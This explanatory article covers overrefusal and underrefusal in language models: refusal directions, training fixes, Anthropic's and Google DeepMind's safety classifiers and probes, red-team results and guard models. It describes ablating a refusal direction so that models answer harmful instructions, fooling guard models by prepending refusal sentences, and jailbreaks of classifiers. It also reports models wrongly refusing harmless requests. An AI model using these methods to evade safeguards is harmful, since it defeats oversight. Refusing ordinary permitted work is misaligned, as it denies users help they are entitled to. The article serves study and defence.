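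The wording of the refusals in the training data matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons after it. They trained several open models on the full refusals, the statements alone, or the reasons alone.

Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on full refusals, which opened with a stock statement and then gave reasons. This model would not explain how to blow up a balloon. Moving the stock statement to the end of the refusal raised the figure to 60%. Training on the reasons alone raised it to 71%, or 80% when the reasons named the specific act that the user had asked about.

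After training on the reasons alone, the model still answered 2% of harmful prompts on one test set, but on another the share rose from 2% to 6%. A looser threshold could explain the second result but not the first, so the model probably got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kim and Kim argue that stock statements encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. The same opening fits every harmful prompt, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a word like "blow". To give reasons that fit the request, it has to use more of the request's meaning.

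### Refusal directions

Researchers can also study refusal by looking at a model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. To find a refusal direction, they separately average the points for harmful prompts that the model refuses and the points for harmless prompts that it answers. The refusal direction is the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one.

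Let x be the list of numbers at some layer and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers can then steer the model towards refusal by replacing x with

x + αr,

where α is the strength of the steering. They can also remove the direction by replacing x with x − (x·r)r, which subtracts however much of r the list contains.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions answered many more of them after the researchers removed one direction from the models' internal activations. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless instructions.

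The quantity x·r, which measures how far a prompt lies along the direction, acts as a kind of risk score. Steering adds the same amount to every prompt's score, because

(x + αr)·r = x·r + α.

Adding 10 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 10, and it leaves the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts unchanged. Later layers might still process the two kinds of prompt differently, so the effect on refusals has to be measured.

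*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did this for 11 directions, each taken from a different category of request, such as hate speech, help with crimes, or questions with missing information. Many of the directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Yet steering along any of them produced a similar tradeoff. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, steered along a general safety direction:

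| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 70 |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 38 |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

As strength increases, the rates of correct and wrong refusals rise together until the model refuses everything. The gap between the two rates, Youden's J, is largest at intermediate strengths. A moving threshold would produce the same pattern, because J is zero both when the model refuses nothing and when it refuses everything.

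The gap without steering is also zero, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of prompts that the model had handled correctly and incorrectly. So the jump from 0 to 70 points is not good evidence that mild steering improves discrimination. As steering strength rises from 10 to 30, the separation on the bell-curve model falls from about 2.3 to 1.7, so stronger steering may make discrimination worse.

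The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some made the model stress that it was an AI, while others made it express confusion or cite the law. The directions also had something in common, since removing any one of the 11 from Gemma overturned at most 14% of its refusals of harmful prompts, but removing a direction built from a mix of categories overturned 81%.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

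A direction in a model's internal activity can make the model refuse without representing harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate harmfulness direction by comparing a model's internal activity at the last token of the user's request with its activity at the last of the formatting tokens between the request and the answer.

At each point, the researchers located a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Wrongly refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmful cluster by the end of the formatting tokens. The model's activity had at first marked these requests as harmless, but the model refused them anyway. Harmful requests that the model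 answered showed the reverse pattern.

This could also mean the model changes its assessment of harm between the two points. To rule that out, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although it makes models refuse ordinary requests.

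Later work supports the distinction more strongly in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the test with the added question and found that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B. A similar result for Llama 3.1 8B disappeared when the researchers compared it with equally strong steering in a random direction.

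*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in its late layers, along nearly perpendicular directions. The model detected harm in much the same way in every language but refused unevenly across them. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even a very strong harm signal did not make a model refuse when the parts that carry out refusals were missing. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) also found that a model can lose much of its refusal behaviour and still detect harm.

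If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can overrefuse for two reasons. It may mistake a harmless request for a harmful one, or it may represent the request correctly and refuse anyway. In the second case, the model already contains the information needed to better distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness clusters to build a classifier called Latent Guard. It performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier, and was particularly good at recognising harmless requests that the model had refused.

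However, the internal harm signal can be weak. In the multilingual model, the averages for harmful and harmless requests were at most 0.95 standard deviations apart along the harm direction. A classifier that used only this signal would have to flag about three-quarters of harmless requests to catch 95% of harmful ones. A classifier that combined many directions could do better.

The signal can also respond to a request's subject instead of its purpose. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a small Gemma model that normally answered a prompt about a laboratory experiment but refused it when the researchers amplified an internal feature associated with infectious disease. A biology student's question might activate the same feature strongly enough to cause a refusal.

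### Training fixes

Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the safety training, correctly labeled, reduces overrefusal, but models trained this way still refuse some of these prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces the remaining errors to the way training examples interact.

Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to fit that example better. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful examples in Llama 2 7B were very similar. They attribute this partly to refusals being repetitive, which fits Kim and Kim's finding about stock statements. Similar gradients add up, so together they push the weights strongly in a few directions.

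That push also affects harmless lookalikes. Let m be the log-probability that the model refuses a lookalike minus the log-probability that it gives the correct helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes m by about

η × ḡ·(g_refuse − g_answer),

where ḡ is the combined gradient of the harmful examples, and g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients for refusing and answering the lookalike. In their measurements, ḡ overlapped more with g_refuse than with g_answer, which makes the change positive. Learning to refuse harmful prompts can therefore make the model more likely to refuse harmless ones, even if every training label is correct.

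Their method, GOAL, has two parts. The first finds the ten strongest directions in the gradients from harmful prompts and removes them from the gradients from harmless lookalikes, so that training on the lookalikes changes the weights in other directions. It leaves the harmful gradients unchanged, because weakening them could make the model less safe. The second part adds a training penalty that pushes the two groups of prompts apart in the final layer, because in plots of the model's internal activity they looked distinct at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers.

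The researchers trained three models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless prompts that look harmful. The table compares GOAL with the original models and with standard training on the same kinds of data. OKTest, like OR-Bench, measures wrong refusals, while JailbreakBench and STL, a collection of four safety tests, measure harmful answers.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | OKTest prompts refused | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, STL |
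|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Original | 37.8% | 36.0% | 10% | 2.5% |
| | Standard | 41.9% | 25.3% | 4% | 2.3% |
| | GOAL | 29.9% | 12.7% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 73.5% | 24.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| | Standard | 34.0% | 7.7% | 4% | 2.1% |
| | GOAL | 23.0% | 3.0% | 4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 80.0% | 28.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| | Standard | 41.0% | 6.0% | 3% | 0.2% |
| | GOAL | 27.0% | 3.0% | 3% | 0.2% |

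Gemma made fewer errors of both kinds on every test in the table, so it got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers slightly more often on STL than it did originally, so a looser threshold may explain part of its improvement. In both Llama models, standard training with correctly labelled lookalikes produced most of the reduction in wrong refusals. GOAL reduced them further, but by less.

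The OR-Bench results probably overstate how well the method works, because some of the training lookalikes came from other prompts in the same benchmark. OKTest is a fairer test, since none of its prompts were in the training data. The safety scores allow little comparison because the original models already gave few harmful answers, and a difference of one percentage point on JailbreakBench is a single prompt.

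Other fixes work at different stages. *SAVeR²* (2026) is a method for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. When a harmless request resembles a harmful one, the method rewards the model for checking whether the request is safe, concluding that it is, and answering it. *HARC* (2026) ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together during training, mainly to prevent jailbreaks from suppressing the refusal while the harm signal remains.

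In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reduce wrongful refusals without retraining the model. They noticed that when a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a real answer are still among its candidates for the next word. Their method identifies words that signal a refusal by comparing the model's word probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt, then makes those words more or less likely depending on the request. On average, it reduced refusals of harmless prompts that resemble malicious ones by 10.35% and increased refusals of malicious prompts by 0.13%. Because both errors fell, a change in the refusal threshold alone cannot explain the improvement.

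### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Researchers need a model's weights to steer or retrain it, and small models require little enough compute for repeated experiments. Researchers can show that a factor, such as the wording of the refusals, causes overrefusal in a given model by changing only that factor.

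These experiments cannot show how much of the overrefusal in frontier systems has the same cause. After Xue and colleagues trained a model with Alpaca, it refused 96% of school maths problems. Developers of frontier models use far more varied training data and can correct such failures before release.

Even small models differ in what their refusals depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusals depended on a signal for harm in two and on broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. A fix that strengthens the link between harm and refusal might therefore help one model and do little for another.

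In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps behind refusals in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for specific dangers, such as backdoors in software, feed into more general features for harmful requests, which lead to refusals. They suggest that the model learns about specific harms during its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training connects those harms to refusal. If the connections are too broad, a harmless question about a dangerous subject could activate them, as in the small Gemma model. However, their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they did not measure overrefusal.

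Frontier systems also have safety classifiers, which experiments on trained refusal leave out. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* attributes false positives in Claude Fable 5 to these classifiers. Retraining the model to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would not help a user whose request the classifier had already blocked.

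## How safety classifiers use context

Developers can give a safety classifier the user's request, the model's answer, both, or the model's internal activity as it writes. Anthropic has published error rates for classifiers of all these kinds, which help show how much each addition of context or computation improved the results.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic's first system, from early 2025, started with a constitution, a written list of content to block and content to allow. The example constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* covers chemical weapons. It blocks help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and allows subjects such as common medicines and school chemistry. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The "harmless" list includes ransomware and Ponzi schemes,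 because these classifiers were built for a single purpose and other safeguards covered other dangers.

A language model without safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic filtered out accidental refusals and added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added ordinary requests from contractors, then trained two classifiers on the whole collection. It adapted both from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model.

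The input classifier scores each request, and the system blocks the request if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the main model begins to answer. After each token, the output classifier re-estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as that estimate passes a second threshold. A late stop can still be an underrefusal, because the user may have already read harmful material. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 1.17% produced harmful material before the output classifier stopped the answer.

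The researchers set the two thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrong refusals. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Another allowed a rise of at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

If the limits on wrong refusals stay fixed, a classifier that is better at recognising harmless requests will miss fewer harmful ones. Adding the training examples generated from the harmless list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Without those examples, the classifiers presumably give harmless requests higher scores, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the limits, and more attacks score below it.

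*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with hacking. Google DeepMind chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, counting the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the miss rate.

This doesn't mean that they considered a wrong refusal ten times as bad as a miss. The weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. With a base rate b, the expected cost per request is

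b × C_miss × (miss rate) + (1 − b) × C_false × (false positive rate).

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it is right to weight the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the false negative rate when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. This weighting implies about the same tradeoff as the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example, although it seems to favour users over safety.

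### What the first classifiers achieved

In automated tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The tests used about 10,000 generated prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 0.38% figure comes from a separate test on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It is the difference between the refusal rates with and without the classifiers. This difference amounts to 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. Nobody had labelled the conversations as harmless, so some of the extra refusals may have been correct. The figure applies only to the rules about chemical weapons.

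Broader rules led to more refusals. The prototype that Anthropic opened to outside attackers also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With better training data and recalibrated thresholds, a later version with the same rules refused about 1.74%. It also let through fewer of the attacks that people had tried on the prototype. Because both error rates fell, the later version was probably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype and never got to adapt them to the later version.

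Wrong refusals were also unevenly spread. Claude refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat, and the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they caused on general traffic. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer difficult chemistry questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of these errors came from the classifiers' limited ability.

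Starting from a model that already had safety training made the classifiers worse. The researchers suggest that such a model may treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, even though only some of it is harmful under the constitution. If so, a classifier can inherit the same overly broad associations that cause overrefusal in chat models.

### Scoring the answer together with the question

The first output classifier received the answer without the question, so it could miss code words such as the "food flavorings" mentioned earlier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then each new piece of the answer together with the conversation so far.

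Anthropic compared the two designs by paying people to attack them (red-teaming). It set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so that neither had the advantage of being stricter on that reference set. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

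Thirteen serious vulnerabilities were found in 695,000 queries to the old design, compared with two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, from 0.01871 to 0.00885 per thousand queries. The exchange classifier also refused less live traffic (0.038% compared with 0.073%). Together, these results suggest that it is better at distinguishing harmful content from harmless content.

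The red-team result is weaker than the rates suggest, because the red team found only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of them by chance about one time in four. The rates were even closer for attacks that worked on all eight questions, at four in 695,000 and one in 226,000.

Context was not the only difference between the two systems. The exchange classifier used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku to check answers, while the old output classifier was smaller, so the new design needed about 50% more compute. A larger output classifier might have caught more attacks even without the question as context. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic argues that this matters little because the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is.

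Anthropic's exchange classifier was its standard input classifier run on whole exchanges, with no special training. This favours context as the explanation because it rules out new training examples as the source of any improvement, though the classifier's greater size could also explain it.

### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second classifier

To save computing power, Anthropic next built the two-stage system mentioned earlier, called a cascade. Its first classifier screened all traffic and was about a third the size of the second.

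The system refuses a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. Its false positive rate is therefore

F = F₁ × F₂,

where F₁ is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage flags, and F₂ is the share of those that the second stage also flags. The first stage passed on about 10% of traffic, but the system refused only 0.036%. The second stage cleared all but about one in 280 of the exchanges it received, so the first stage's many false alarms led to very few refusals.

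But a cascade increases misses, because the second stage never receives the harmful exchanges that the first stage fails to flag. If each stage caught 97% of the harmful exchanges it received, the cascade would catch only about 94%. The first stage therefore needs a very low threshold, and Anthropic set it to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

The cascade used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. An updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute to a third, so the two-stage design cut it by less than a further factor of two. Attackers found five serious vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

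### Linear probes

The main model has already processed the conversation, and its internal activity contains information about harm. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses this activity directly. At each token t, it calculates

z_t = W·ψ_t + b,

where ψ_t is the list of the model's internal activity at that token, joined together from all its layers, and W and b are numbers learned in training. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z_t)) turns the score into a probability. The score resembles the measure of how far a prompt lies along a refusal direction, except that training chooses the direction that best separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

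A probe needs almost no extra computation. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Anthropic estimates that a probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Scores for single tokens are erratic, so during training Anthropic averages each score with those of the 15 tokens before it. If one harmless word scores 20 and the other 15 score −4, the average is −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. The word alone would have had a probability of almost 100%. In use, the system keeps a running average instead,

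s_t = αz_t + (1 − α)s_{t−1},

where α determines how much the newest token counts. This requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training also has to deal with labels that apply to a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probability for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Anthropic instead multiplies the training penalty at each token by a weight

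w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_k/τ),

where z̄_t is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange, and τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. A token with a score of 4 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −3. In the conversation that turns harmful, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In the harmless one, a single high score dominates the penalty, so training works hardest on the moments most likely to cause a false alarm.

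With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

### Combining the two scores

In Anthropic's final system, a probe screens everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using both scores:

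z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Averaging helps most when the two make different mistakes. If two classifiers each have a separation of d′ and their scores have a correlation of ρ among requests of the same kind, the average of their scores has a separation of

d′ × √(2/(1 + ρ)).

If two classifiers each have a separation of 3, each wrongly refuses 8.8% of harmless requests when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Averaging their scores reduces wrong refusals only to 7.6% if the scores have a correlation of 0.9, but to 3.4% if the correlation is 0.5. Anthropic found that, on attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers did, and used far less compute.

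Google DeepMind's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It uses the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and sends the request to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when the score is between the thresholds. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Gemini alone, although Kramár and colleagues report wide margins of error.

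### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate of its first classifiers. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports a refusal rate for Anthropic's newer version of the first design. The table compares all four systems in that paper, with compute shown relative to the first design.

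| System | Compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The old design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers, refused only 0.073% of traffic in this comparison. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore happened without exchange classifiers, cascades or probes. The final system refused about a third less than the old design but a third more than the exchange classifier. Its clearest gain over the exchange classifier was that it used about one-fortieth of the compute.

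The original figures also measure different things, since 0.38% is an increase in refusals per conversation and 0.05% is a flag rate per query. If conversations average five queries, a rate of 0.05% per query could affect up to 0.25% of conversations. The rules behind the first figure cover only chemical weapons, while the final system's rules also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which would tend to raise the number of flags. Under similarly broad rules, the best first-generation system refused 1.74%, so the drop from that figure was much larger than 87%.

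The traffic and the thresholds were different too. Anthropic took the first figure from a small sample of Claude.ai users. The second came from a month of queries to a newer model, collected in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic set the first system's thresholds to add at most 0.5 percentage points of refusals on longer WildChat conversations, and set the later exchange classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Some of the drop could therefore come from thresholds set to produce fewer refusals.

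Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but it is a flag rate, so it also includes any harmful queries the system caught.

It is harder to tell whether the final system misses more harmful requests than the first, because Anthropic tested the first version on generated prompts and the final one with human attackers. The attackers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. But if the final system had been no harder to break than the two before it, they would still have had about a 50% chance of finding one or none.

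Together, the three newer systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence that the newer systems are harder to break, but the campaigns also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave attackers sample questions with their marking schemes.

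A universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly every question in a field, may exist even if testers don't find one. Nobody in the paid program found one for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, nobody in the original program had found one for the first-generation prototype, but one team did within a week in a public demonstration in February 2025.

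Later systems refused less live traffic than the old design and were probably harder to break, so they seem to offer a better tradeoff between overrefusal and underrefusal. Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% cannot show how much better the tradeoff is, or how much of the improvement came from context.

### Long prompts and long sessions

More context can also make classification harder. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly source code. Some contained a request for help with an attack, and the others were harmless. They had trained the probes and set the thresholds using only short prompts.

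| How the probe combines token scores | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Highest single-token scores, from 20 scoring heads | 0% | 82.1% | 0.18 |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.96 |

Averaging token scores over the whole prompt dilutes the effect of a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest single score avoids this, but in a prompt that long, some harmless token is likely to score high. Taking the highest average over any short stretch of tokens works much better because a harmful request usually spans several words. New thresholds for long prompts might have helped the two weaker probes, so the difference in J may overstate how much better the strongest probe separates harmful prompts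 from harmless ones.

Google DeepMind began using probes in Gemini after this work, but the probe it selected for further tests still had trouble telling harmful cybersecurity requests from harmless ones. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. It missed 26% of longer conversations that turned malicious over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of those conversations but flagged 20% of harmless ones on similar subjects, while the probe flagged 11%.

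Coding agents are also difficult to monitor because one session can contain hundreds of harmless steps and a single harmful one. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a Reflection AI model. The probe carries a small memory from one token to the next, so each score can depend on what happened earlier in the session. The researchers also labelled each request, action or explanation separately instead of giving a whole session one label.

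With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general language model given each passage with its earlier context, caught 72.7%. Since both had the context, the difference probably comes mostly from the probe's specialised training on about a million labelled passages.

Several other kinds of probe trained on the same labels were about as good as the probe with memory at detecting whether a session contained any harm. The probe with memory was better at finding where the harm occurred. That can reduce overrefusal in a way that session-level error rates don't capture, because a system that locates one harmful step can block it and let the rest of the work continue.

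The probe did worse than language models in some comparisons. Alfano and colleagues found that, at the same setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, while three language models that scored whole sessions flagged at most 0.09%. The language models were also better at separating single harmful requests from harmless security questions when few false alarms were acceptable.

### Shortcuts in guard models

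A classifier can receive the whole exchange and still base its decision on a few words. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in guard models, which are open safety classifiers that label requests and answers. Like exchange classifiers, they receive both the user's prompt and the answer.

The researchers first examined the training data and found that in WildGuardMix, a public dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another dataset, only 114 of the 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. A guard model trained on such data can learn to classify an answer containing a refusal as safe, whatever else the answer contains.

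To test for this shortcut, the researchers added three stock refusal sentences, one at a time, to answers that stayed harmful. They counted how often at least one of the sentences changed a guard model's label from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they added neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France. The table gives results for sentences placed at the start of the answer.

| Guard model | Changed by a refusal sentence | Changed by a neutral sentence |
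|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The first three models were trained on the two datasets that Feng and colleagues examined. The two Nemotron models were trained on data with more varied safe answers, including explanations of the danger and offers of other help. Refusal sentences affected these models little more than neutral sentences did. The five models differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that the training data caused the shortcut. But the pattern resembles overrefusal in chat models, where a narrow range of refusals in training also encourages reliance on superficial cues. The resulting error in guard models is missed harmful content rather than wrong refusals.

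In three families of guard models, the smaller version was on average 6 to 7 percentage points more vulnerable than the larger one. Greater size reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not eliminate it. Anthropic filtered accidental refusals out of its generated training data, which might weaken this association, but Feng and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers.

They also tried finding the internal components most responsible for the shortcut and switching them off, which doesn't require retraining the whole model. Across seven guard models, this cut the average share of labels changed by a refusal sentence from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms, hardly changed on unaltered answers.

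That average does not show that some models' thresholds changed. After the repair, Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77% of unaltered harmful answers, up from 64%, but its F1 score fell slightly. These figures imply that the number of harmless answers it wrongly flagged rose from about 80 to about 170.

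## Whether more capable models refuse more accurately

A model can be more capable because it is larger, is newer, or has more time to reason before it answers. Each of these has sometimes reduced overrefusal and underrefusal together, but none has done so reliably.

### An audit of 21 open models

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 open-weight models that used about 340,000 English prompts from four public test sets. OR-Bench supplied 80,359 safe prompts and 655 toxic ones, and XSTest supplied 450. ToxiGen contains about 250,000 machine-written statements, half of them toxic, about 13 groups of people. BOLD has 7,201 harmless prompts, taken from Wikipedia, about people of different races, genders, professions and beliefs.

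A judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. An answer to a toxic prompt counted as underrefusal only if it was unsafe.

Overrefusal and underrefusal were almost uncorrelated across the models (−0.032). Four models show how widely the combinations of the two rates varied on OR-Bench. The last column shows the result of applying the bell-curve model to the published rates.

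| Model | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B differ mainly in their refusal thresholds. Llama refuses readily and DeepSeek hardly ever does, but their ability to tell harmful prompts from safe ones is fairly similar. Qwen-2.5-7B, which is about the same size, has a better tradeoff than either. Qwen and Llama each gave only one or two harmful answers in 655, but Qwen wrongly refused less than a tenth as many safe prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two-fifths of the safe prompts and still gave harmful answers to more than a tenth of the toxic ones.

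Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests, but a sample of 21 models is too small to support that. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result also depends heavily on one model, Airavata, without which the published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.38. With Airavata included, correlating the models' ranks instead of their percentages gives about −0.3. Stricter models may therefore tend to help somewhat less with harmful requests, though this tendency is much weaker than the rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of toxic and safe prompts in the original OR-Bench study.

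The underrefusal figures are also less certain than the overrefusal ones. When a second judge, Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled the same replies, the two judges' overrefusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, but their underrefusal rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's underrefusal rate on ToxiGen at 0.11%, and the other put it at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about indirect help and answers with disclaimers. Both judges were also among the models in the audit, so each labelled its own replies.

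The published XSTest overrefusal rates look too low. Each one matches a whole number of prompts out of 450, so the denominator probably includes the 200 unsafe prompts as well as the 250 safe ones. Llama-3-8B's published rate of 4.22% would be 19 prompts, or 7.6% of the safe ones.

### A tradeoff within each model

A correlation near zero across models does not mean that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other. If c is the criterion (the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two bell curves), a model's miss rate M and false positive rate F are

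M = Φ(c − d′/2) and F = Φ(−c − d′/2).

Raising c makes the model refuse less, so M rises and F falls. Raising d′ reduces both. Models differ in both c and d′. Differences in c make the correlation between M and F across models more negative, while differences in d′ make it more positive.

Suppose two models have a separation of 2 and two others have a separation of 4. In each pair, one developer has chosen a cautious threshold and the other a permissive one.

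| Separation | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Permissive | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | Cautious | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| 4 | Permissive | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 4 | Cautious | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Two of these models each wrongly refuse 6.7% of harmless requests, but one misses 31% of harmful requests and the other misses 0.6%, so the overrefusal rate alone cannot distinguish them. Each developer still faces a strict tradeoff, because changing the threshold only moves a model between the two rows for its own separation.

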